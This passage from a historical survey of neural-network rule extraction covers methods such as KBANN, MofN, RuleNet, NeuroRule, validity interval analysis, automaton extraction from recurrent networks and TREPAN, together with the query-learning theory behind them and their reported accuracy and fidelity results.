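Starting rules can also omit a concept entirely. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added five hidden units to the splice-junction network, each connected to a stretch of 20 letters. Both the network and the extracted rules became more accurate. The new units had no names, so the rules identified them only by their position in the sequence, and biologists would have to work out what they stood for.

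Bad starting rules could keep a network from learning. Towell and Shavlik also used artificial problems for which they knew the correct rules, and damaged those rules before giving them to KBANN. One problem was to recognise when exactly two of six conditions hold. With 7 of the 15 damaged rule sets for this problem, the network couldn't learn even the training examples, although an ordinary network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47% of the cases. When the network did learn, MofN usually recovered the correct rules, and in all but one case it needed fewer examples than the network did to classify everything correctly.

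### Keeping a network close to rules

MofN depends on weights that fall into clusters, which KBANN's starting weights encourage. Other researchers had no starting rules and changed the training instead.

The RuleNet system (1992) went furthest. In *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky trained it to convert one four-letter string into another. In one task, if the first letter is f, g or h, or the third is a, b, c, d or i, the output is the fourth letter, then h, then the second letter, then the first. So "cldk", whose third letter is d, becomes "khlc". The network has to discover both the rules and the groups of letters they refer to.

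RuleNet has one condition unit per rule. These units compete, ideally until only one is on, and the winner switches on the weights that move letters to their new places. A weight template is a pattern of weights that corresponds exactly to a rule. For the condition "the second letter belongs to group X", the template has a positive weight on the unit for X in second place, zeros everywhere else, and a threshold of half the positive weight. Training starts with a single rule. After 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the algorithm replaces the learned weights with the nearest template and adds another rule. It repeats this process until the rules cover every training example.

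On four sets of strings, RuleNet was right on 100% of new cases. Two networks without templates were right on only 7% to 35%, although they had learned the training examples perfectly. The comparison favoured RuleNet, because McMillan and colleagues had generated the strings from exactly the kind of rule that it can express. They also tried a language task, in which the network had to work out, for example, who is acting in "The boy broke the window". RuleNet found six rules, which gave the right answer for 84% of 1,307 new sentences.

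Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* applied templates after training instead of during it. For each unit, the method finds the M-of-N template closest to the actual weights. For unit Z in the earlier example, the template for "at least 2 of {A, C, F}" has a weight of p on each of those three inputs, zero on the others and a threshold of 1.5p. This template fits best at p = 6.6, and no other M-of-N template fits as closely, so the method gives the same rule as MofN.

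Trying every template is difficult because a unit with 20 inputs has over 46 billion possible M-of-N expressions. Alexander proved that if inputs take the values −1 and 1, instead of 0 and 1, the method needs to try at most one template for each choice of M and N. That leaves 110 templates for a unit with 20 inputs.

Alexander and Mozer questioned whether rules written as weighted sums like MofN's were completely symbolic, and thought they might be too detailed for people to interpret easily. Their own rule for identifying a promoter requires only that at least 5 of 13 listed letters be present. It classified 87.6% of test cases correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network. On two other problems, predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes and diagnosing breast cancer, the rules' accuracy was within a percentage point of the networks'.

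### Pulling weights into clusters

Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, made ordinary networks suitable for MofN by using soft weight-sharing, a training method that Nowlan and Hinton had designed to improve accuracy on new cases. It minimises

C = λE − Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ).

E is the network's error on the training examples, and λ sets how much the error counts. The second part is a penalty on the weights wᵢ. Each pⱼ is a bell curve over possible weight values, and πⱼ is that curve's share of the mixture. A weight far from every curve's centre adds much more to the penalty than one near a centre, so training pulls the weights into groups. Training adjusts the centres and widths of the curves at the same time. Craven and Shavlik gave each unit its own set of curves because MofN clusters the weights of one unit at a time.

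Craven's thesis reports results for promoters and for NETtalk, a task about the pronunciation of English words:

| Accuracy on test cases | NETtalk | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 87.0% | 92.1% |
| MofN rules from those networks | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| C4.5 rules | 79.9% | 86.5% |

The extracted rules were significantly more accurate than C4.5's on both tasks. When Craven repeated the extraction on networks trained without soft weight-sharing, the promoter results were essentially the same. On NETtalk, accuracy was 83.1%, and the only clear difference was that the rules had 724.5 conditions instead of 616.1. Soft weight-sharing therefore made the rules shorter but didn't account for their accuracy.

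### Pruning until the rules are short

Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu, at the National University of Singapore, simplified the network before extracting rules from it. According to Craven, their 1995 method pruned weights, reduced each hidden unit to a few possible activations, retrained the network, and then extracted rules unit by unit. *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995) applied similar ideas to databases, where short rules can also be used as search queries.

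Their main example uses invented records of people with nine attributes, including age, salary and commission. A person belongs to Group A in three situations:

- under 40, with a salary of 50,000 to 100,000
- 40 to 59, with a salary of 75,000 to 125,000
- 60 or over, with a salary of 25,000 to 75,000

Training adds a penalty that pushes small weights towards zero and stops large ones from growing too much. The pruning algorithm then looks for links that can each be removed without making a correct output wrong. Suppose a link into a hidden unit has weight w, and the link from there to an output unit has weight v. Removing the first link changes the output unit's total input by at most |v·w|. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so the output changes by at most |v·w|/4. If every correct output is within 0.35 of its target, for example, a change of 0.1 can't push the error past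 0.5. The effects of several removals can add up to more than that, but the algorithm retrains the network after each round. It stops when accuracy on the training examples falls below a chosen level, here 90%.

Pruning reduced the network from 386 links to 17 and from four hidden units to three, although the layer sizes in the paper imply 356 links at the start. The algorithm then grouped each hidden unit's activations into clusters. Two units ended up with three possible values and one with two, which made 18 combinations, few enough for Lu and colleagues to list them all. Five of them led to Group A. Replacing the hidden values with the inputs that cause them gave four rules, plus a default of Group B.

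This avoids assuming that a hidden unit is either fully on or fully off. One of the three units had a middle value of 0.24, and with the other two units at −1 and 0, that value led to Group A.

The four rules are equivalent to the original definition, whereas C4.5 produced 18 rules. The comparison is a bit unfair to C4.5, because Lu and colleagues had divided salary into steps of 25,000 and age into steps of 10 years before training, and every boundary in the definition falls on one of those steps. C4.5 had to find the boundaries itself and got values such as 98,469.

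Three of the rules also mention commission, which isn't in the definition. In these data, commission is zero exactly when the salary is at least 75,000, so the network could use one in place of the other. The rules are right for this database but would fail if the company changed how it paid commission.

### Is it still the same network?

In his thesis, Craven objects in general to methods that need special training. A network trained in an unusual way tends to learn different things from an ordinary one. If the ordinary network predicts best, someone who extracts rules from a more readable network has "really dodged the issue", because the best network is still unexplained.

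NeuroRule prunes a network to make its rules easier to read, but this can reduce accuracy. Across the eight classification problems that Lu and colleagues report, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three test sets, equal on one and less accurate on four. They say that the networks were more accurate before pruning, and that a stricter limit on pruning would preserve more of this accuracy but make the rules more complicated. The rules describe the pruned network, so someone using the unpruned one would have rules for a different and less accurate model.

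The researchers who changed the training could reasonably answer that the readable network may be the one worth using. McMillan and colleagues argue that networks do better on rule-governed tasks when they incorporate rules, and RuleNet far outperformed the alternatives in their string experiments. Knowledge-based networks also tended to beat ordinary ones. Shavlik went further and asked whether training could keep a network's weights within a "comprehensible" range throughout.

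This answer works when the task follows rules of the expected form, or when people already roughly know the rules. It doesn't help someone who has a finished network and can't retrain it. Alexander and Mozer's templates come closer because they apply after training, but the method still assumes that units are nearly on or off. On promoters, its single readable rule was 6.6 percentage points less accurate than the network.

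## The theory of questioning a network, 1987 to 1996

Someone who can't retrain a finished network can still run it on any input. By the late 1980s, learning theorists were working out how much a program can learn by asking questions, though most weren't thinking of neural networks. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) was thinking of expert systems that question their human instructors.

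Angluin defined six kinds of query, three of which matter most for rule extraction. They are easy to see on the five-input unit, which outputs 1 when x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not-x5} are true:

| Query | What it asks | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Which class does this one input belong to? | x1 and x2 true, the rest false | 1 |
| Subset | Does every input in this region belong to class 1? | All inputs with x1 and x2 true | No: x1, x2 and x5 together give 0 |
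| Equivalence | Is this description exactly right? | "If x1 and x2, then 1, otherwise 0" | No: x1 and x3 together also give 1 |

A human expert may find even a membership query awkward. In Angluin's example, a program that needs to ask about a tumour with a particular combination of features would have to produce a realistic X-ray showing exactly those features. A trained network can answer a membership query in a single run. Angluin also expected experts to make mistakes, but when the aim is to describe the network, its answers can't be wrong.

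The other two queries are much harder, because a single run checks only one of the many inputs they ask about.

Angluin showed that random test cases can replace equivalence queries if an approximate answer is good enough. The program tests its i-th candidate description on (ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)/ε random cases and stops if the description is right on all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final description is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, this takes 106 cases for the first candidate and 231 for the tenth. This amounts to a guarantee of fidelity, but only for cases from the same source as the test cases.

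Some functions take impractically many queries to learn exactly. Suppose a network outputs 1 for a single combination of n binary inputs and 0 for all others. A learner using membership queries may have to rule out 2^n − 1 combinations to find it, which is 1,048,575 for 20 inputs. Random testing would miss that combination too, but the omission would hardly affect fidelity if the combination were as rare as the others, though it could still matter if that case were the dangerous one.

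### Dropping conditions one at a time

Angluin proved that a program can learn a set of conjunctive rules exactly and quickly if none of the rules contains a negated condition. With m rules and n inputs, it takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and m·n membership queries. Ten rules on 50 inputs would therefore take at most 11 equivalence queries and 500 membership queries.

The five-input unit fits the theorem if "not-x5" replaces x5 as an input, because every input can then only push the unit towards 1. The algorithm starts with no rules, so any case in class 1 is a counterexample. Suppose the first one has all five inputs true. The algorithm then tries to do without each in turn:

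1. Without x1 the output is 0, so x1 stays.
2. Without x2 it is still 1, so x2 goes.
3. Without x3 as well it is 0, so x3 stays.
4. Without x4 it is still 1, so x4 goes.
5. Without not-x5 it is 0, so not-x5 stays.

This leaves "if x1 and x3 and not-x5, then 1", one of the unit's three rules. Two more counterexamples lead to the others.

Each step sets the dropped inputs to 0, as Saito and Nakano's test did. This is safe here because 0 is the worst case for every input. That isn't generally true of a network with hidden units, so a single run can't show whether a condition is needed, though a subset query would. Angluin's algorithm adapts one that Leslie Valiant published in 1984, which used subset queries and could handle negated conditions. The running time of Valiant's algorithm depends on the number of most general rules, which can be exponentially larger than the number of rules needed.

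### Theorems about decision trees

In 1991 Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour proved, in *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum*, that an algorithm can approximate any function that a small decision tree can express, using only membership queries. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs, the size of the tree and the precision required. The theorem assumes that each input is true or false and that all combinations of inputs are equally likely.

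The proof rewrites the function as a weighted sum of parities. A parity is 1 if an even number of some chosen inputs are true, and −1 if an odd number are. With n inputs there are 2^n parities, and their weights are called Fourier coefficients. The lecture notes *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* set out the argument in steps:

1. Every path in a tree is a conjunction, and the coefficients of a conjunction add up to at most 1, ignoring their signs. The coefficients of a tree with s leaves labelled 1 therefore add up to at most s.
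2. Most of them must be tiny. At most s²/ε coefficients are as large as ε/s, and keeping only those gives a mean squared error of at most ε.
3. Membership queries can find the large coefficients. The algorithm divides the parities into groups according to which of the first few inputs they use, and discards any group whose combined weight is too small. To estimate that weight, it runs the function on pairs of cases that agree on all the remaining inputs. Random examples would rarely include such pairs.

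For a tree with 20 inputs and ten leaves labelled 1, at most 10,000 of the 1,048,576 parities are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, so rounding the output gives the wrong class for at most 4% of inputs. The theorem shows that a program can learn what a tree computes, but the program produces a weighted sum of thousands of parities, which nobody could read, instead of a tree.

In *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993) applied the same algorithm to sets of conjunctive rules. They proved that it can do slightly better than guessing on any reasonably small set, again if all inputs are equally likely.

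Nader Bshouty removed the assumption about how common the inputs are. *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993) proves that a program with membership and equivalence queries can learn any function of true-or-false inputs exactly, in time polynomial in the number of inputs and the size of the smallest decision tree for the function. Bshouty split the function into parts that each suit Angluin's method. For example, the function that is true when exactly one of x1 and x2 is true equals (x1 or x2) and (not-x1 or not-x2). Switching an input from false to true never makes the first part false, and switching one from true to false never makes the second part false. The algorithm learns each part by dropping conditions, then joins the parts with "and". The result is again an exact description of the function, but not a tree.

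Bshouty (2025) continues to develop this theory in *On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions*, which covers any function that combines d monotone functions. A function is monotone if turning an input on never turns the output off. One example of such a combination is a network with d hidden threshold units and no negative weights from the inputs. The running-time bound grows exponentially with d, so it is of little use for networks with many hidden units.

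Ehrenfeucht and Haussler had proved in 1989 that a program that outputs a tree can efficiently learn trees of a fixed rank from random examples alone. Rank measures how bushy a tree is. A leaf has rank 0. A test whose two branches have equal rank has a rank one higher, and any other test has the higher rank of its two branches. The seven-leaf tree for the five-input unit has rank 2. The running time is exponential in the rank, but the rank grows at most with the logarithm of the tree's size.

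### What extraction researchers used

Craven's thesis takes the term "membership query" from Angluin and discusses Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's theorem and Bshouty's in its chapter on TREPAN, an algorithm that uses only membership queries. Craven used the theorems to ask how the effort of extraction might grow with the fidelity required, not to design TREPAN, which grows its trees much as ordinary tree-learning programs do.

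Craven points out that nobody knew an efficient way to learn decision trees in general from random examples. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's theorem doesn't cover numerical inputs such as blood pressure, and nobody knows in advance what rank of tree a given network requires. The theorem's guarantee also fails if the program makes up its own test cases, as TREPAN does, because they don't come from the true distribution. Extraction has an advantage over ordinary learning here, because the network can label any number of real cases whose correct class nobody has recorded.

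Valiant's subset queries came before the first extraction methods, but there is less evidence that they directly influenced those methods. Gallant and Thrun both built tests that answer such queries for neural networks. In his paper, Thrun describes the problem as checking ranges of activation and doesn't mention query learning.

### Proving a rule for every input it covers

Gallant's 1993 test runs the network on ranges instead of single values. The program fixes the inputs named in the rule at the values the rule requires and gives every other input the range from 0 to 1. It then calculates the lowest and highest total that each hidden unit could receive, turns these into a range of activations, and does the same for the output unit. If even the worst output in that range gives the class the rule predicts, the rule holds for every case it covers.

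Gallant's test avoids a mistake in Saito and Nakano's test, which could accept the rule "if x1 and not-x2 and not-x3, then 1" even when x4 also had to be false for the unit to output 1. If x4 can be either true or false, the unit's total ranges from −1 to 1, so Gallant's test rejects the rule.

But the test can also reject correct rules. Suppose a network has a single input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden units with activations x and 1 − x. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each and a threshold term of −0.4. The two activations always add up to 1, so the total is always 0.6 and the network always gives class 1. Gallant's test calculates the range of each hidden unit separately, which is 0 to 1 for both. These ranges allow a sum as low as 0, and therefore a total as low as −0.4, so the test can't confirm the rule "always 1". Real networks can contain such pairs, because two logistic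 units with exactly opposite weights and biases have activations that add up to 1.

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, strengthened the test by also working backwards from the output. The method, validity interval analysis, is a proof by contradiction:

1. Assume that the rule's conditions hold but the network gives the other class.
2. Working forwards, narrow the range of each unit's activation using the ranges in the layer before it.
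3. Working backwards, narrow each range again, using what the next layer requires.
4. Repeat. If no values are left for some unit, the assumption was impossible and the rule is proved.

Thrun narrows the ranges of activations with linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum within linear limits. The logistic function isn't linear, but it always increases, so a range of activations corresponds to a range of total inputs. This makes all the limits between two neighbouring layers linear.

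Working backwards solves the example. If the network gave class 0, the two activations would add up to at most 0.4, so each would be at most 0.4. Then x would have to be at most 0.4 for one unit and at least 0.6 for the other, which is impossible.

Adding a second input y, with hidden units y and 1 − y, defeats Thrun's method as well. If the threshold term is changed to −1.4, the total is still always 0.6, but assuming class 0 now implies only that the four activations add up to at most 1.4. Any one of them could be 1 if the others were 0, so the method cannot narrow any range and finds no contradiction. It fails because, as Thrun recognized, linear programming treats each layer of weights separately and so does not account for two hidden units depending on the same input.

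Passing bounds through a network remains central to neural-network verification, which aims to prove that a network behaves safely for every input in a region. Modern verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound each unit by linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. In the example, adding x and 1 − x then gives exactly 1. When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases.

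Thrun tried validity interval analysis on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. Each rule began as a single random position, and the program widened the allowed range of each angle as long as it could still prove the rule. One rule kept only two of its ten original limits, so that a position was safe if the second joint was at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. This rule covered 17.1% of all positions.

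| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half of the positions, which doesn't fit these figures.)

Each of these rules is provably true of the network, which most extraction methods could not guarantee. But 10,000 rules are too many to read, and they still leave out 15.6% of positions, mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Each rule describes a box, and no finite number of boxes can exactly fill a region with a curved edge. Thrun doubted that rules could be both accurate and compact for every network, and suggested that networks may be "their own best description".

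### Why a perfect test would be slow

No quick test is likely to avoid such failures altogether, because of a link to satisfiability. This is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values meets every requirement in a list, where a requirement might be "x1 or not-x2 or x3". Satisfiability is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly.

A small network can encode any such list. For the requirement above, a hidden threshold unit with the total x1 − x2 + x3 + 0.5 is on exactly when the requirement holds. The network has one such unit for each requirement, and its output is 1 if all of them are on and 0 otherwise. The rule "always 0" is then correct only if no combination of inputs meets every requirement, so a fast test for whether any given rule is correct would also solve satisfiability quickly. Unless satisfiability can be solved quickly,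 a fast test that never accepts a wrong rule must fail to confirm some correct ones.

The same network shows that finding the shortest set of rules is hard, since the set of rules for class 1 is empty exactly when the requirements conflict. More generally, Golea (1996) found in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* that in many cases extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability, and that learning rules directly from the data is NP-hard too. So training a network first doesn't necessarily make rules easier to find.

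These results concern the worst case. Training might never produce a network like the one that encodes satisfiability, and Thrun reports that validity interval analysis usually finished reasonably fast. Still, the results explain why researchers kept settling for approximations, limits on rule length, or tests that sometimes fail.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Golea later wrote a survey with three other researchers, *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998). The survey notes that most extraction methods had dealt with feedforward networks, where signals run from input to output without loops. A separate line of work dealt with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and feed the activations of their hidden units back in at the next step, so that earlier symbols can affect the answer.

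The natural description of such a network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. For instance, an automaton that accepts only strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row needs four states: one each for strings ending in no 0s, one 0 and two 0s, and one for strings already rejected.

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted automata by dividing each hidden unit's activation range, from 0 to 1, into q equal parts. With N hidden units this makes q^N cells, and each cell that the network reaches counts as a state. The program starts from the network's initial activations, feeds in each symbol and records which cell the network moves to. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically.

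The result depends on q, so Giles and colleagues repeated the extraction with several values and several networks. They chose the automaton that appeared most often and had the fewest states. They tested this method on a random ten-state grammar that a program generated and they didn't look at. Three of the four networks they trained learned all the examples. They extracted the correct automaton from one network with ten hidden units at q = 2, and from one with six hidden units at q = 2, 3 and 4. Other values of q mostly gave automata with more than 100 states.

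The networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%, but the extracted automaton made no mistakes. Giles and colleagues weren't surprised, because small errors in a network's activations can build up over a long string. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, traced this to unstable states and showed how to build a network whose states stay stable. Because the automaton matched the grammar perfectly but differed slightly from the network, its accuracy was higher than its fidelity, much like that of the rules from MofN.

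### Is the automaton really there?

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that an automaton extracted from a network's activations can be an illusion. Two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input. The extraction program instead treats nearby activations as the same state, and in some networks nearby activations soon move apart.

As an example, Kolen took a recurrent network with three state units and started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step some points gave different outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread across all the activations that the network eventually visits. Dividing the activation space into smaller cells would only delay this spread. An extraction program that follows one point from a cell records a definite next state, although other points in the cell may go elsewhere.

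The other half of the argument concerns how the observer divides up what they see. Suppose an observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and notes only whether it is on the right or the left. This gives sequences such as "rrrlll", in which the two counts differ by at most one. No finite automaton can describe the sequences from wheels of every speed, because it would have to compare counts of any size, so a more powerful context-free grammar is needed. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions, there are three counts to match, and even a context-free grammar isn't enough.

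The wheel argument is less of a problem for someone studying a single network, because the complexity comes from pooling wheels of many speeds. A wheel with one fixed speed produces at most three different sequences. Kolen specified the unstable network's weights instead of training them, so the example shows that extraction can fail, but not how often it fails in trained networks.

Giles and colleagues also had a partial defense, since they got the same automaton from three different ways of dividing up one network, which would be a strange coincidence if the division alone had created it. But their method ignored the much larger automata that came from other divisions, and those may have reflected real details of how the network behaved. Choosing the smallest automaton makes more sense for guessing a grammar than for finding out what a network does. Kolen accepted its use for guessing a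 grammar, where an engineer wants an automaton and throws the network away.

Das and Mozer instead changed the network, grouping its activations into discrete states during training. They assumed that the true states were discrete and that differences within a group were noise. Like the methods that kept weights close to rules, their method makes the description of the network more reliable by restricting what it can learn.

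Later work was more favorable to extraction than Kolen's warning might suggest. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe earlier results as showing that extraction from second-order networks, the type Giles had used, is "relatively stable". Giles co-wrote the paper, and those results mostly come from grammars that a small automaton can describe exactly.

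Kolen also pointed out that Angluin had published a good algorithm for learning automata in 1987. It uses membership and equivalence queries, and its running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. It needs only the answers to its queries, so it can build an automaton without dividing up a network's activations. In 2018 researchers used it to query recurrent networks.

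## TREPAN and the first trees taken from networks, 1994 to 1996

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik designed TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts decision trees from ordinary feedforward networks, to overcome earlier methods' lack of generality and scalability. It needs only a network's outputs, so it works regardless of how the network was built or trained.

A general method works on many kinds of network, but RuleNet, MofN and Setiono and Liu's pruning method needed special training. Hayashi's method needed a special architecture, and Fu's needed hidden units that were almost fully on or off. Many methods also accepted only inputs with a few fixed values, so they could not use a raw blood pressure reading.

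Scalability concerns both running time and the length of the output. A decompositional method produces rules for every hidden unit, so its output tends to grow with the network, even if the larger network computes nothing more complicated.

Craven noticed that the most general methods tended to scale worst. Thrun's validity interval analysis accepts numerical inputs and almost any feedforward network, but it lacked an efficient way to search for rules, and the rules were often too specific. Alexander and Mozer's templates cover huge numbers of M-of-N expressions quickly, but only for a narrow class of networks. Craven also objected that no existing method gave users real control over how much fidelity to give up for a shorter description.

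In 1994, Craven and Shavlik made their first attempt at a better method by treating extraction as learning instead of search. Their algorithm, which *Understanding the data* lists as REAL ("Rule Extraction As Learning"), learned conjunctive or M-of-N rules from the training examples and from further queries to the network. It was more efficient than conventional search in their experiments. But it relied on subset queries about whole regions of inputs, which are hard to answer for a network with hidden units. It also still produced rules, which can leave some inputs uncovered, and this experience led Craven to trees.

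TREPAN uses only membership queries, Angluin's term for questions about single inputs. The name stands for "trees parroting networks", although Craven says the real inspiration was the metaphor of a trepan, a surgical saw for opening skulls. TREPAN can describe any model that takes a list of feature values and gives a class, not just neural networks.

### Inventing cases for the network to classify

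An ordinary tree-learning program such as C4.5 divides its training examples at every test, so it soon runs short of them. If it starts with 303 patients, then after five tests that each split the group evenly, it has fewer than ten left for choosing the next test.

TREPAN first replaces the correct class of each training example with the class the network gives it, even when the network is wrong. It then generates more examples and has the network classify those too. In the thesis experiments, it used at least 10,000 examples at each node, a point in the tree where it chose a test or a class. If 40 training examples reached a node, TREPAN generated another 9,960.

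To make the invented cases realistic, TREPAN uses the training data to estimate how common each value of each feature is. For a feature with a few fixed values, it counts how often each one occurs. For a numerical feature, it places a narrow bell curve on every training value and adds the curves together, so new values can fall between the old ones. It then draws a value for each feature separately.

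An invented case also has to satisfy the tests above its node. For a test on a single feature, TREPAN draws from the permitted values. An M-of-N test can be satisfied in more than one way, so TREPAN has to choose which conditions to enforce. In Craven's example, cases reach a node if x1 is above 0.4 and at least one of two conditions holds: x1 is below 0.6, or x2 is true. Values of x1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and x2 is true half the time. Once x1 is above 0.4, the first condition has a probability of 1/3 and the second 1/2. TREPAN picks one of the two to enforce, in proportion to these probabilities (40% and 60%), and draws everything else at random.

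This shortcut slightly distorts the sample. In the example, 40% of the invented cases meet both conditions, compared with 25% if x1 and x2 were drawn freely and the cases that failed the test were discarded. That method would avoid the distortion but would be slow where few draws pass.

Drawing each feature separately is a bigger problem, because it ignores how features depend on each other. With data that recorded sex and pregnancy, TREPAN could generate examples of pregnant men. It partly remedies this by re-estimating the frequencies at a node from only the training examples that reach it, if a statistical test shows that these frequencies differ from those higher in the tree. If the tree split on sex, the men's branch would then contain no pregnancies.

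TREPAN also never uses the same feature in two M-of-N tests on one path. Otherwise, finding a case that satisfies all the tests could become a satisfiability problem.

### Choosing which leaf to split

Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always splits the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is measured on those cases alone. Suppose a tree has two unfinished leaves:

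| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

TREPAN splits leaf B before leaf A because B has the higher score, even though six times as many cases reach A. A leaf's score is the share of all cases that reach it and get a different answer from the tree than from the network. Splitting a leaf can therefore raise the tree's fidelity by at most that share, which is 4 percentage points for B and 3 for A.

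### Building an M-of-N test

TREPAN's tests can be M-of-N conditions, an idea from ID2-of-3, a tree-learning program that Murphy and Pazzani published in 1991. The search starts from the best test on a single feature. It then tries adding one condition at a time, either leaving M unchanged or raising it by one. For instance, "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}".

The thesis version of TREPAN compares tests by information gain, which is the entropy before a test minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by group size. For two classes, entropy is −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in class 1. It is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when all the cases belong to one class.

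The five-input unit, which outputs 1 when x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not-x5} are true, shows how the search can proceed. If all 32 inputs are equally common, 8 are in class 1 and the entropy is 0.811.

| Test | Class 1 among inputs that pass | Class 1 among inputs that fail | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.311 |
| 2 of {x1, x2} | 6 of 8 | 2 of 24 | 0.298 |
| 2 of {x1, x2, x3} | 8 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.311 |
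| 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not-x5} | 8 of 10 | 0 of 22 | 0.586 |

The best single test is x1, and adding any second condition lowers the gain. A search that kept only its best candidate would therefore stop at x1. TREPAN keeps the best two, so "2 of {x1, x2}" stays in the search, and two steps later the gain almost doubles.

The final test is wrong only for the two inputs where x1 is false and the other three conditions hold. A second test, on x1, separates these two inputs from the rest. The tree then has two tests with five mentions of features and matches the unit exactly.

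With 10,000 cases and many features, such a search will always find some condition that improves the gain very slightly. To keep tests short, TREPAN adds a condition only if it significantly changes how the test divides the cases. Once the test is complete, it drops any condition it can without losing gain.

### Deciding when a leaf is pure enough

TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when it is confident that nearly all the cases there belong to one class. Suppose the network has given the same class to all n cases drawn at a leaf. By a standard approximation, the true share of that class is then at least n/(n + z²), where z depends on the significance level and is 1.645 for 5%. Requiring this share to be 1 − e or more gives the number of cases needed:

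n = z²(1 − e)/e.

For e = 0.05 this is 1.645² × 0.95/0.05 = 51.4, so 52 cases are enough. If even one of them belongs to another class, the leaf still needs splitting.

The approximation is slightly too lenient here. If 5% of the cases at a leaf belonged to the other class, 52 random draws would include none of them 6.9% of the time. An exact test at the 5% level needs 59 draws.

For the thesis, Craven tightened the significance level to 1%, which raises the number to 103 if e stays the same. This made little difference, because TREPAN classified at least 10,000 cases at each node before making the check. A leaf passed only if all of those cases had the same class.

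Craven relied mainly on other limits to keep trees small. TREPAN stopped at 31 tests, the number in a complete tree of depth five. It added tests one at a time, producing a larger tree at each step, and selected the tree that agreed best with the network on a held-out tenth of the training data. Finally, if all the leaves below a test gave the same class, TREPAN replaced the test and everything below it with a single leaf.

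### Results on six tasks

Craven's thesis compares TREPAN with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3+, an improved version of ID2-of-3 that Craven wrote for the purpose. Both of these learn trees directly from the data. The six tasks were:

- recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA (20,000 examples)
- diagnosing heart disease (303 patients)
- predicting the stress of letters in English words, a part of the NETtalk task (5,438 examples)
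- recognising promoters (468 examples, a larger and harder set than Towell and Shavlik's)
- diagnosing faults on telephone lines (2,686 examples)
- predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes (435 members)

For the telephone task, TREPAN extracted a decision tree from an ensemble of 20 networks that voted on each case and had nearly 11,000 weights and biases in total. Craven believed this was the first use of rule extraction on something other than a single network.

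| Task | Networks' accuracy | C4.5 | ID2-of-3+ | TREPAN | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
| Congress | 92.2% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

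(The summary of the same chapter gives the fidelity for Congress as 97.7%.)

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both kinds of tree learned directly from the data on five of the six tasks, and the difference was significant on three (protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults). On NETtalk, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate than TREPAN. Craven attributes this mainly to the limit of 31 tests, because the fidelity of the NETtalk trees was still rising as they grew.

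Craven chose these tasks because networks did better on them than tree-learning programs did. The results therefore show that extraction can preserve much of a network's advantage when there is one, but not how often extraction is worthwhile.

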